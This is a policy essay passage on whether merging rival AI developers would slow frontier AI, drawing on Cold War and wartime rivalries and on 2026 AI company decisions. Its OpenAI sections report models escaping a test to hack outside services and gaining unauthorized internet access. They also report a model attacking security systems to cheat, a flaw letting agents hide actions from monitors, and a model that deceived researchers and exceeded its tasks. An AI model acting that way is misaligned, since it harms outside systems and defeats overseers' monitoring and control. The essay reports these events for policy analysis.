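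It is hard to say how much of the failure was due to the quarrel. The Soviet Union started late, spent too little and lost Korolev halfway through. But Smithsonian Magazine suggests that the late start mattered less than a chaotic system in which managers ran their own fiefdoms, while NASA ran its program from the top down. The engines' later history supports this view. Kuznetsov's engineers finished theirs after the N1 program had ended, and in 2013 an American Antares rocket reached orbit on two that had been in storage for decades (another Antares exploded the next year after one of its Kuznetsov engines failed). The engines that Glushko had offered for the N1 went on to power the Proton, a successful satellite launcher. Either type could probably have been made to work with the best engine builders and test stands.

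### The German reactor groups

German physicists began working on nuclear fission almost two years before the United States made a serious effort. They wanted to build a reactor, in which each splitting uranium atom releases particles called neutrons that split further atoms. The reaction sustains itself, or becomes *critical*, only with enough uranium in one place. Otherwise too many neutrons escape. The German design also needed heavy water, a rare form of water that slows the neutrons down. Almost all of it came from one plant in Norway, which Allied saboteurs and bombers put out of action in 1943.

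*Tracking the journey of a uranium cube* (Koeth and Hiebert, 2019) describes three groups that ran separate series of experiments in Berlin, Leipzig and Gottow, a village south of Berlin. Werner Heisenberg led the Berlin group and Kurt Diebner led the one at Gottow. The groups competed for the same uranium and heavy water under weak scientific management, and some of the physicists disliked each other intensely.

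Late in the war, Heisenberg's group moved to a cave under a castle in Haigerloch, in southwest Germany. There it hung 664 uranium cubes of about five pounds each on cables in a tank of heavy water. The reactor did not become critical. Heisenberg later wrote that the reactor had been only a little too small, and a modern computer simulation confirmed that it could not have worked as built. Koeth and Hiebert say the design might have worked with 50 percent more cubes, about 996 in all.

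Koeth found documents in the US National Archives about roughly 400 more cubes of the same size, left over from an experiment that Diebner's group abandoned. Together the two groups had about 1,064 cubes, slightly more than the estimated number needed. Koeth and Hiebert conclude that the Germans would have been significantly closer to a working reactor if they had pooled their uranium.

Combining the two groups' uranium might still not have produced a working reactor. The margin was less than 70 cubes, and a larger reactor might have needed more heavy water than Heisenberg had. The groups were also not completely separate, since Diebner reportedly sent some cubes to Heisenberg (Turner, *Nazi bomb plot cubes could finally be identified*). The rivalry clearly helped in one way, because Diebner's group tried cubes while Heisenberg's was still using uranium plates, which worked less well. A single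 group under Heisenberg, the more famous of the two, might have had all the uranium but kept using plates. Even a working reactor would have been a long way from a bomb, and the war was nearly over.

Nobody forced the German reactor groups to share their uranium and heavy water. Eisenhower and Brezhnev could settle a dispute by funding both sides, but no German official could order another 300 uranium cubes and a tank of heavy water in the last winter of the war. The physicists didn't know how far ahead the Americans were, and some hoped that being first to build a reactor would save the reputation of German physics, which gave them reason to hurry and to fight over the credit.

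### Why rivalry added missiles but delayed the Moon rocket and the reactor

The table compares the conditions in the four cases.

| | Money | Shared inputs | Outside threat | What the leader knew | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thor and Jupiter | Ample, at the expense of other weapons | Mostly separate teams and factories | Soviet missiles, then Sputnik | Advisers called the missiles almost identical | Both entered service |
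| Soviet missiles, about 1969 | Ample | Mostly separate bureaus | American missiles | Rival promises about untested designs | Both bureaus' missiles entered service |
| Soviet Moon rocket | Short | Engine builders and test stands | The American Moon program | An expert commission gave a clear answer | Four failed launches, then cancellation |
| German reactor | Short | Uranium and heavy water | Allied invasion | Weak management, little news of American work | No working reactor |

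Where money was ample, the leader could end a quarrel by funding both teams, and the rivalry produced a second system. This is related to the soft budget constraint, since each team could expect the government to keep it going. Funding both teams didn't solve the problem when they needed the same scarce resource. Kuznetsov couldn't use any test stand that Glushko was using, and splitting the uranium between two places produced no reactor.

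Better information did little to help leaders choose, even though Eisenhower had excellent advisers and Khrushchev had a unanimous commission. It mattered more whether the losing team had other work. Glushko did, so he could refuse to cooperate. Chelomei lost the UR-200 in 1964 but soon had other missiles to build, so even Khrushchev's clearest choice ended a project without eliminating the rival team.

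Outside threats made leaders less willing to stop any team. In 1957 the Pentagon was holding back both missile teams while it compared them, but it stopped doing so within a week of Sputnik's launch. Threats also gave Soviet designers a way to justify whatever they already wanted to build, because their leaders couldn't easily check what the Americans were doing.

These cases are good evidence that rivalry under one government can slow a program down, but four cases are weak evidence of how often it does. People remember these rivalries because they were bitter or expensive, and historians are less likely to write about rivals who worked quietly and well. We also can't know how the N1 would have fared with Glushko's help. The most useful comparison is between the two Soviet cases, because the country, many of the officials and some of the designers were the same, while the missile bureaus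 had far more money and test facilities than Kuznetsov did. That comparison is still imperfect, because a rocket to the Moon was a much harder project than another missile.

A merged AI program could have plenty of money and still be short of chips. Suppose the next big advance needs a training run on half of the program's chips, but teams A, B and C have a third each, so none of them can start. The director could solve this by *compute pooling*, which means combining separate developers' computing power so that one project can use all of it. Leaving the chips divided would delay the run, but delay alone wouldn't make anyone more careful. The N1 was years late, and its engineers still launched it without ever testing the whole first stage on the ground.

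## What have AI companies done with rival teams under one owner?

Google had a version of the divided-chips problem in 2022, when two of its laboratories were each training large language models. A company's chief executive has most of the powers that the director of a merged AI program would want, and can set a team's budget, move its chips to another team or close the team without a legislature's approval. Google, Meta and OpenAI have each used these powers on their own AI teams, mostly to end duplication or go faster. OpenAI also stopped some of its most advanced training twice in 2026, for a few weeks in total.

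### Google combines its two laboratories

Google founded Google Brain in California in 2011 and bought DeepMind, a London company, in 2014. The two laboratories had separate leaders and habits. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that DeepMind's founders had spent years asking for more legal independence and that Google had refused.

The laboratories' language models show what the separation cost. In March 2022 DeepMind published a study, known by the name of its model Chinchilla, on how to spend a fixed amount of computing power. Training a language model takes roughly

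computing = 6 × parameters × tokens,

where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. DeepMind found that a model should get about 20 tokens for each parameter. About a week later, Brain published PaLM, which had 540 billion parameters but had learned from only 780 billion tokens, or 1.4 per parameter. By DeepMind's rule, Google would have got more from the same computing power with a model about a quarter of that size and nearly four times as much text. PaLM's training was over by the time the study came out, but researchers in a single laboratory might have learned of the result sooner.

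Jeff Dean, who then led Google's AI research, later recalled writing in a one-page memo that Google was being stupid to split its chips, people and ideas among several efforts. In April 2023 Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, merged the laboratories into Google DeepMind under DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis. He promised responsible development, but he expected combining the teams to "significantly accelerate our progress in AI".

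The merged laboratory released its first joint model, Gemini, that December. Major new versions followed in February and December 2024 and in March and November 2025. The merger probably helped, but Google had started to hurry before it. In December 2022, two weeks after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, Dean told employees that Google had to be more cautious than a start-up because mistakes would do more harm to its reputation. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, less than two months later and opened it to the public in March 2023, while Brain and DeepMind were still separate.

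Google's publication rules changed similarly. According to The Washington Post, Dean told researchers in February 2023 that they could share papers only after Google had turned the work into products. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind was holding back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. The first restriction came before the merger, so competition from OpenAI explains the secrecy better than the merger does.

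In 2024, Pichai moved more model-building teams into Google DeepMind, along with researchers on responsible AI, so that those researchers would be closer to the people building the models. This arrangement can give safety testers more influence but make them less independent. Kahn noted that by 2026 Google was releasing models more slowly than OpenAI and Anthropic. However, falling behind competitors is different from deliberately slowing a team.

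### Meta cuts jobs but protects its leading team

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, set up a research lab called FAIR in 2013 under the computer scientist Yann LeCun. In February 2023 it created a separate group to build products with generative AI. The Information reported later that year that Meta researchers working on two competing language models had fought over computing power, even though they worked for the same company. One of the models was Llama, which Meta continued to develop, but several of its creators left.

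Meta's Llama 4 models disappointed many developers in April 2025. The company also postponed Behemoth, the largest of them, because its engineers were struggling to improve it enough, according to The Wall Street Journal. Meta was willing to hold back its most advanced model, but over quality rather than safety.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, responded by reorganizing. In June 2025 Meta agreed to pay about $14 billion for 49 percent of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to run a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Wang soon divided it into four groups. One, TBD Lab, would train the most advanced models, and the others would handle long-term research, products and infrastructure.

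In October Meta cut about 600 jobs from the division but none from TBD Lab. Wang told employees that a smaller team would need fewer conversations to reach a decision. LeCun left soon afterwards to start a company. Meta was concentrating on the frontier, though an outsider who counted staff might have thought it was scaling back its AI work. Dunleavy's theory that officials prefer small, elite offices fits this better than Niskanen's.

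The reorganization also didn't end arguments about what the leading team was for. The New York Times reported in December 2025 that some senior executives wanted Wang's group to help improve Facebook and Instagram, while Wang wanted to catch up with OpenAI and Google first. The group's first model, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026, about nine months after Zuckerberg announced the division. Meta kept the model closed, though it had let outsiders download the Llama models. In a merged AI program, a team that wants to train the next model might have a similar argument with an agency that wants help with the current one.

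### What happened to OpenAI's 20 percent

In July 2023 OpenAI started a team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, a problem it called *superalignment*. OpenAI promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over the next four years.

This promise was less generous than it sounded. It was based on a past total, so the team's share of computing power would shrink as the company's use grew. Suppose the company had secured 100 units by that July. The team would get 20 units, or 5 a year. If the company used 50 units in the first year and doubled its use every year after that, the team's share would fall from 10 percent in the first year to just over 1 percent in the fourth.

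The team apparently didn't get even that much. Kahn reported in Fortune in May 2024, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the matter, that the company had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and that the team's use never came close to 20 percent. Jan Leike, who led the team with OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, resigned that month. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had come second to "shiny products". OpenAI broke up the team and moved its remaining members to other groups.

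Most of Kahn's sources were anonymous, and outsiders can't check how many chips the team could have used well. But Leike and the company's leaders, who were among those best placed to know, clearly disagreed about how many the team needed, and the leaders controlled the supply. In 2025 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described deciding who gets chips as "pain and suffering", because people wanted them for so many good projects.

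By August 2026 OpenAI was devoting a lot of computing power to a different kind of safety work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described new monitors that watch advanced models as they train and work. The company estimated that monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity being monitored. The resemblance to the old promise is a coincidence. OpenAI had decided that it couldn't safely run its newest models without monitors, so the people who wanted to train those models needed the monitors too. The superalignment team's research, by contrast, might have proved useful years later, and in the meantime it took chips from everyone else.

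### OpenAI stops some of its training

The monitors were a response to an accident. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a controlled test and hacked into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI immediately stopped running its advanced models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models meant for release. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scores well.

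On August 7 OpenAI said it couldn't rule out "critical" hacking abilities in an upcoming model, Astra. It would therefore slow Astra's development and test it more before any release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described this as possibly the first public example of a leading AI company slowing a model because of such concerns.

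The company was following its own rule. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires extra safeguards during development once a model reaches the Critical level, regardless of release plans. A group of OpenAI leaders recommends the safeguards, but top leadership can reject the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision. This is a gate in the sense used earlier, though the people who decide whether the model may pass also want the model.

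OpenAI put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for more than two weeks. Smaller training runs, other research and product work continued during that time. The company moved safety and alignment research into more secure environments before other work. It restarted the large run on August 28, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), but was still holding back some smaller experiments.

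By then, OpenAI had concluded that Astra did reach the Critical level, meaning it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI also reported that Astra behaved better than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one set of simulated tests, based on the Hugging Face accident, researchers gave the models very hard or impossible hacking tasks and tempting ways to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried to cheat this way in 56 percent of the tests, and Astra never did.

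OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on September 3. Brockman said he personally believed the company had reached artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

Later that month, a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. It set teams of AI agents to attack its defenses, fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on October 1, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Reuters also reported that two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, had found a weakness earlier in the year that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI had full authority over its teams but didn't know everything its models could do unobserved. It said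 it had since fixed the weaknesses affecting its main safeguards, but the two groups hadn't checked the fixes.

### The model that OpenAI shelved

On September 28, while training was still paused, OpenAI said it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reported that the model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorized behavior. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*, cited a Wall Street Journal report that in tests the model had tried to deceive researchers and had gone beyond its assigned tasks. The previous Astra model's good results a few weeks earlier had evidently not carried over to GPT-6.1 Astra, which is an argument for testing every version.

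OpenAI's own researchers had raised the concerns, and its leaders acted on them at some commercial cost. The leaders also had self-interested reasons to wait. A model that exceeds its instructions can harm customers and bring lawsuits. AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day, while their companies faced pressure over the misuse of their models. Chips were also scarce. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that demand for GPT-6 Astra had already led OpenAI to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. A company that can't serve all its customers loses less by postponing another product.

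OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, as Mowshowitz noted. That month, OpenAI acknowledged in *Managing frontier AI risk* that stricter safety requirements were slowing its releases.

### Did development slow, or only release?

Both slowed, but for different lengths of time.

| What OpenAI held back in 2026 | How long | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks in the summer | Smaller runs continued under stricter controls |
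| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | More than two weeks, until August 28 | The run restarted |
| Training of its most capable models | At most 11 days, until October 1 | Training resumed with tighter security |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI shelved it in late September | GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November |

The summer and September pauses add up to at most 25 days, or about 7 percent of a year. If all frontier work had stopped on those days, a yearly advance of 300 would fall to about 280 under the formula from the beginning. The real loss could be smaller because other research continued, or larger because the biggest run waited longer and OpenAI said that securing its research had brought "great cost and delays".

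OpenAI had already trained GPT-6.1 Astra when it decided not to release it. Training the model had advanced the frontier, which includes unreleased systems, and the researchers kept whatever they had learned from building it. The model that reached the internet, not GPT-6.1 Astra, caused the September pause in training. The pause ended three days after the announcement about GPT-6.1 Astra.

Even the releases stayed frequent. OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 Sol on June 26 and GPT-6 Astra ten weeks later. GPT-6.2 Astra followed eight to thirteen weeks after that, depending on its exact date in November. The wait for OpenAI's best model was therefore about as long as the previous one, despite the shelved version in between. These dates don't show how much each model improved, though, and OpenAI might have released even faster without the pauses.

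The monitoring could have a more lasting effect. Suppose OpenAI has 120 chips for running a model during training. If every 100 chips running the model require another 20 for monitoring, only 100 of the 120 can run it, a loss of 17 percent for as long as the rule lasts. The loss affects only the monitored activity, and the company can make up for it by buying more chips.

### Has any owner kept its leading team slow?

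None of these three owners slowed its most advanced team for safety reasons and kept it slow. OpenAI came closest, but its pauses lasted only weeks. They may have shown that a company can stop a large training run, add safeguards and start again, but they didn't show that an owner can pause frontier development for a year.

In earlier cases of restraint, AI companies mostly delayed release. Anthropic had a working version of Claude in 2022 but didn't release it until the following March, partly to avoid speeding up the industry. It kept developing the model while it waited. Google held back its chatbots for longer, which is why Noam Shazeer quit in 2021, but Brain and DeepMind kept training larger language models.

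Google before ChatGPT is the nearest example of an owner without a close rival. It had two leading AI laboratories and little competition for its main products. It was slow to release chatbots but not to develop the technology behind them, and it abandoned its caution about release within months of ChatGPT's success.

The companies made all the later decisions under heavy outside competition, so we can't tell from them what an owner would do without it. Google and Meta reorganized their teams to catch up with other companies. When OpenAI paused in August, Anthropic was insisting that its safety measures were good enough to continue, and both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). A merger of all the American companies would remove that pressure, though foreign developers would remain.

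In September, OpenAI's Sam Altman talked to employees about a voluntary pause together with rival companies, which Siddiqui thought the companies might find hard to agree on. OpenAI later proposed common rules that would require every developer to show that its safeguards worked before passing certain levels of ability. It argued that a company that holds back alone can lose ground, and said its own pause had hurt its competitive position, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). The proposal didn't settle where the first level should be or how a developer would pass it.

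OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* suggested a stricter rule, requiring written safety evidence before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. If the company applies this to every run, it could slow its leading team for longer than the pauses of 2026 did. But OpenAI's leaders would still decide how much evidence is enough while Anthropic and Google train their next models.

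## Would the authority itself want to go slower?

If the American companies merged, one director could stop them all from training new models, so Anthropic and Google would not continue while OpenAI paused. But a director who can take chips away from a team during a pause can also give every chip to the fastest team and cancel a month of tests. American presidents could have stopped nuclear testing in any year between 1963 and 1992 but chose to continue. The director of a merged program might have all the powers needed to slow down and still want to hurry, especially if Congress founded the program to beat China.

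### A longer lead or a faster rival

In their note for Forethought, Hadshar and Davidson raise the idea that a merged program could speed up first and pause later. That depends on how far behind China would be by then.

Suppose American companies working separately would reach human-level AI in month 24 and China in month 30. The Americans could then stop for six months before China caught up. If a merger moved the American date to month 20 and China carried on as before, the Americans could stop for ten months. The table adds two less favorable cases, and all the dates are invented.

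| | Americans arrive | China arrives | Longest pause before China catches up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate companies | Month 24 | Month 30 | 6 months |
| Merger, China doesn't react | Month 20 | Month 30 | 10 months |
| Merger, China centralizes too | Month 20 | Month 25 | 5 months |
| Merger with heavy bureaucracy | Month 27 | Month 30 | 3 months |

In the first, second and fourth rows, a director who used the whole lead would move beyond human-level AI in month 30. The merger in the second row leaves more of those 30 months for examining a system that already exists. In the third row, the pause is shorter than it would have been without a merger, and it ends five months sooner.

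Hadshar and Davidson think that China might well copy an American merger, and might do it faster and more efficiently. China could also try to slow the Americans down, for example by blockading Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, or it could steal the American model, which would end the lead immediately. A single program could probably guard its models better than several companies, but it would attract more serious attacks. Hadshar and Davidson call the overall effect unclear, though their best guess is that a merger would intensify the race with China.

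Even a real lead may be hard to use, because the director won't know China's date. If intelligence agencies put it anywhere between month 22 and month 38, a director determined not to lose will plan for month 22 and pause for two months at most. A pause might also be politically harder for a program founded to beat China, however large the lead.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, whom Meta later hired, opposes an American Manhattan Project for AI on similar grounds. Rivals would notice the project and try to stop it, perhaps with cyberattacks or, in the extreme, attacks on its data centers. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hope that the threat of sabotage will deter every country from trying to dominate the others through AI. If they are right, the director of a merged program would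 have a selfish reason not to get too far ahead.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, are less sure about the sabotage. They think cyberattacks might not work, and they find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over seemingly harmless research. But they don't rule out war if one side seemed about to gain a decisive advantage. The three risks in their title are that the United States could lose the race, the race could start a war, and humanity could lose control of the AI.

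Rendall and colleagues also doubt that China is racing to superintelligence at all. AI research has nothing like the secrecy of the nuclear arms race, and China doesn't talk or behave publicly as if it were trying to get there first. Washington has been inconsistent too, letting Nvidia sell some powerful chips to China. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who thinks the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". China's public behavior can't rule out a secret program. But if China isn't racing now, an American merger could create the rival its supporters wanted to beat, because Rendall and colleagues expect China to feel compelled to race if it comes to believe that the Americans are racing.

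They object that Aschenbrenner's plan to build a lead and then use some of it for safety depends on the government caring about safety once it is ahead. They think the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligent AI would have the right goals.

### How much danger is a lead worth?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang warn that officials in an AI race might accept "a double-digit risk of losing control" rather than fall behind. They compare this to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". The race model's measure of enmity, e, can show how such an official would reason about a pause.

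As before, count an American success as 1, a disaster as 0 and a Chinese success as 1 − e. Suppose the American program has a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster if it carries on. A three-month pause for tests would cut that to 6 percent, but it would also give China a 10 percent chance of finishing first, and China's system would have a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster. Carrying on is worth 0.90 to the director. Pausing is worth

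0.9 × 0.94 + 0.1 × 0.9 × (1 − e) = 0.936 − 0.09e.

The director gains from pausing only if e is below 0.4. At e = 1, pausing is worth just 0.846, so the director carries on, even though a pause would lower the total chance of a disaster from 10 percent to 6.4 percent.

A merger could therefore reduce enmity among teams A, B and C while their shared director's enmity toward China kept the program moving. This could happen even with a careful, well-informed director. In the example, the director knows all the probabilities and would happily pause for three months if China didn't exist, but still refuses to pause.

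### Why the Manhattan Project outlived its first purpose

The American and British scientists who worked on the first atomic bombs mostly feared that Germany would build one before them. In November 1944 an American intelligence team captured papers in Strasbourg that showed German physicists were far from building a bomb. Germany surrendered the following May. The scientists at Los Alamos still hurried to test a bomb by mid-July, when President Truman was due to meet Stalin at Potsdam.

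The United States was still fighting Japan, and in May 1943 the committee that supervised the project had already discussed dropping the first bomb on the Japanese fleet at Truk, in the Pacific. By the end of 1944 the factories for making uranium and plutonium were also finished or nearly finished, so stopping would have saved only the remaining costs, as with team B's overspent project in the soft budget example.

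Officials also had their own reputations to protect, which gave them a reason to finish the bomb that was unrelated to any enemy. James Byrnes, who ran the office coordinating the war economy, warned President Roosevelt in March 1945 that the project's cost was approaching $2 billion and that it would face relentless investigation and criticism if it failed.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist with the British team at Los Alamos, did leave, in December 1944. He had joined because of the German threat, and late that year James Chadwick, the team's head, told him that the Germans had given up their bomb project. Rotblat seems to have been the only scientist who quit for reasons of conscience. Security officers suspected him of planning to spy for the Soviet Union, and he agreed not to tell his colleagues why he was going, so they couldn't easily follow his example.

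In *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985), Rotblat recalled that many scientists stayed on the project because they were curious whether the bomb would work. Some stayed because they hoped it would save American lives in the war with Japan, and some because they worried about their careers. Rotblat also recalled hearing General Leslie Groves, who headed the project, say in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat published this account four decades later, but Groves's distrust of the Soviet Union is well documented.

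Other scientists objected in 1945, mostly to how the government might use the bomb rather than to finishing it. That July, the physicist Leo Szilard and about 70 colleagues in Chicago signed a petition to Truman, but it never reached him.

The bomb project is an extreme case, because few presidents would have canceled a promising weapon in the middle of a war. But it shows how a program started against one rival can continue against another. An AI program started in response to China could likewise continue after China fell behind, because of its uses, its sunk costs or a newer competitor. Secrecy would again make it hard for people inside the program to share their doubts with each other.

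### Why Nixon could stop making germ weapons

On November 25, 1969, President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and do only defensive research. The following February, he added toxins, the poisons that living things produce. The country had been developing such weapons since the Second World War, and Nixon gave them up without waiting for the Soviet Union, still a dangerous rival, to do the same.

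Few soldiers were eager to use germ weapons. Germs take days to make people ill, and a change of wind can carry them toward friendly troops or civilians. They also lose strength in storage. The United States could already threaten retaliation with nuclear weapons. Melvin Laird, the secretary of defense, asked for a review of the program and came to favor ending its offensive side. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep the option of making the weapons, but germ weapons were not what Halperin calls the "essence" of any service, the mission it would fight hardest to keep.

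The program's main champion, the Army's Chemical Corps, was small and in trouble after thousands of sheep died near its Utah test site in 1968, apparently from nerve gas. No large manufacturer depended on orders for germ weapons, and only a few members of Congress had jobs at the main sites to protect. Nixon, who faced criticism over tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, also stood to gain some goodwill abroad. He was more cautious about chemical weapons, which had stronger military support. He promised not to use lethal ones first, but he kept the stockpile.

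Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who advised the government, argued that the United States should stop developing germ weapons for its own security. The weapons might become a cheap way for poorer countries to threaten mass killing, and American research would show them how. Because the United States had a nuclear arsenal, it would be safer if nobody developed germ weapons. An AI director might reason similarly if other countries could copy each American advance within months, since faster progress would then also help the program's rivals.

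The government found new uses for much of what was left. The Army kept a laboratory for defensive research at the program's headquarters, Fort Detrick in Maryland, and in 1971 Nixon turned other buildings there over to cancer research. The production plant at Pine Bluff, Arkansas, became a federal center for studying toxic substances. Some of the staff moved into the new work, while others had to look for jobs elsewhere.

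Not everyone obeyed the president's order. In 1975 Senate investigators revealed that the Central Intelligence Agency had kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin, enough to kill thousands of people. The Soviet Union did far worse. In 1972 it signed a treaty that banned biological weapons but had no system of inspections, and then it secretly expanded its own program until tens of thousands of people worked in it. The United States still didn't return to making germ weapons, partly because it had never needed them to deter an attack.

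Presidents had the power to end both the bomb project and the germ program. Nixon ended the germ program, which had few supporters and a better substitute. Frontier AI in 2026 is much closer to the bomb in these respects, because it has millions of customers, eager agencies and no obvious alternative. A director might find it easier to stop a narrow line of work that few people want, such as models designed to invent pathogens.

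### What governments wanted in late 2026

President Trump's public statements have favored speed. In September he played down the need to check AI development, worried about losing the American edge over China, and argued that winning would help address the risks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). The White House website lists "Lead the World in AI" first among the administration's top priorities. The same website published the *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the order that replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The order mostly concerns wording, but Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, reports that it also gives the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition.

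On the same day, September 29, six companies signed a one-page accord with Trump. It calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by company boards, and mentions possible future laws. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as industry self-regulation. Trump called it "morally binding", while Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it only "a start". The accord could delay a particular model if an evaluator found a fault and the company chose to act on it, but it makes nobody responsible for slowing frontier AI development as a whole.

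The companies' leaders had asked for more than that. *Trump Sees Race Against China as Key Issue on AI Regulation* (Romoser, McGraw and Ramkumar, 2026) reported that on September 12 Amodei, Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis all said they supported a coordinated slowdown. Trump replied the next day that "whoever wins AI wins". Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark described in his newsletter a statement in which about 1,337 AI company employees asked the government to help them pace progress.

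A merger in autumn 2026 would have moved the decision from four executives who said they would slow down together to a president who said he didn't want to. It is easy for an executive to talk about slowing down when rivals haven't agreed to it, and some of the four might have backed out. Still, the shift is awkward for anyone who wants a merger to slow the rivalry. Carter reported that Jay Clayton had been chosen to lead the Super Intelligence Force, which also put coordination under an intelligence chief, whose job includes watching foreign rivals.

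Public ownership could give the government a financial motive not to order a pause. Officials have discussed taking government stakes in the major AI companies, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. If the Treasury owned a tenth of a company worth $1 trillion, a pause that cut the company's value by 5 percent would cost the public $5 billion on paper.

According to Clark's summary in *Import AI 473*, the think tank RAND suggests that the United States should spend money now to keep its options open, because it can't yet know the best route to superintelligence. That could include building the means to pause, though a later president would still have to want to use them.

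Britain's government sounds more worried, but it hasn't asked for a slowdown either. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Andy Burnham warned that AI was approaching a "dangerous tipping point" at which systems could build themselves without human control. He wants the G20 countries to agree on a "Manchester Compact" in 2027. Under its four principles, people could tell when AI was going wrong and step in, developers would report risks and incidents, independent experts would check their work, and AI would serve the public good.

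The first principle could greatly slow AI development if governments took it literally. Britain's AI Security Institute sees "significant limitations" in today's techniques for keeping AI safe, and knows of no dependable proof that those techniques would hold up on stronger models, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). A country that required such proof before each advance would have to stop for now. Burnham's statement doesn't go that far, and Britain has limited power to enforce the principle because the most advanced laboratory in London belongs to Google.

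China stated its long-term aims in older documents. The State Council's 2017 plan calls for the country to become the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030. The council's "AI Plus" plan, from August 2025, aims for more than 90 percent adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2030. Both plans favor speed, but the second mainly concerns using AI in factories, hospitals and offices, which a country can do without being first to superintelligence. China's *Global AI Governance Action Plan*, from July 2025, calls for international cooperation on safety. None of the three documents limits how fast frontier AI may advance.

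### Could an agreement change the director's mind?

In the earlier example, a director with e = 1 refused to pause because China would keep going. If China stopped for the same three months, the pause would be worth 0.94 instead of 0.846, and carrying on would still be worth 0.90, so even the most hostile director would prefer to pause. Transformer reported that Anthropic wants the world to be able to slow or temporarily stop frontier work. On these numbers, an agreement could make a national director want to use that ability.

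The director would have to believe that China had really stopped. Let c be the chance that China cheats, and suppose that cheating gives it the same 10 percent chance of finishing first. To a director with e = 1, the pause is now worth

0.94 × (1 − 0.1c),

which is more than 0.90 as long as c is below about 43 percent. If a longer pause gave a cheat a 30 percent chance of winning, the director would accept only about a 14 percent risk of cheating. Inspectors therefore wouldn't need to be perfect, but they would need to find a violation before it had produced much of a lead.

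They would need to know how many advanced chips each country had, where the chips were, and whether they were being used to train a new model or serve customers. They would also have to check whether researchers were using existing models to design better ones. Rendall and colleagues think it is an open question whether governments would accept that much monitoring. Nuclear negotiators had the same trouble in 1963, when the Americans wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory to check for underground tests and Khrushchev offered no more than three. In the end they banned only the kinds of tests each side could detect from outside.

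Counting chips may also work for only a limited time. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. An agreement that relied on monitoring large data centers could still cover the next few years, and governments could use that time for safety research. They could share the results even without a treaty, since no country gains when a rival loses control of its AI. Similarly, the United States told the Soviet Union during the Cold War about devices that prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons.

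Without an agreement to pause, sharing safety research would do little to change a hostile director's decision. If sharing cut China's chance of causing a disaster from 10 percent to 6 percent in the original example, the director would stop at enmity levels up to about 0.43, instead of 0.40. A joint pause changes the decision far more, because it removes most of the fear of losing.

An agreement would also help the director at home. If team B's leader told a congressional committee that a pause was a gift to China, the director could answer that China had stopped too and would start again if B did. The committee would want to see the inspectors' latest findings.

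## Which features would decide whether a merged program is slower?

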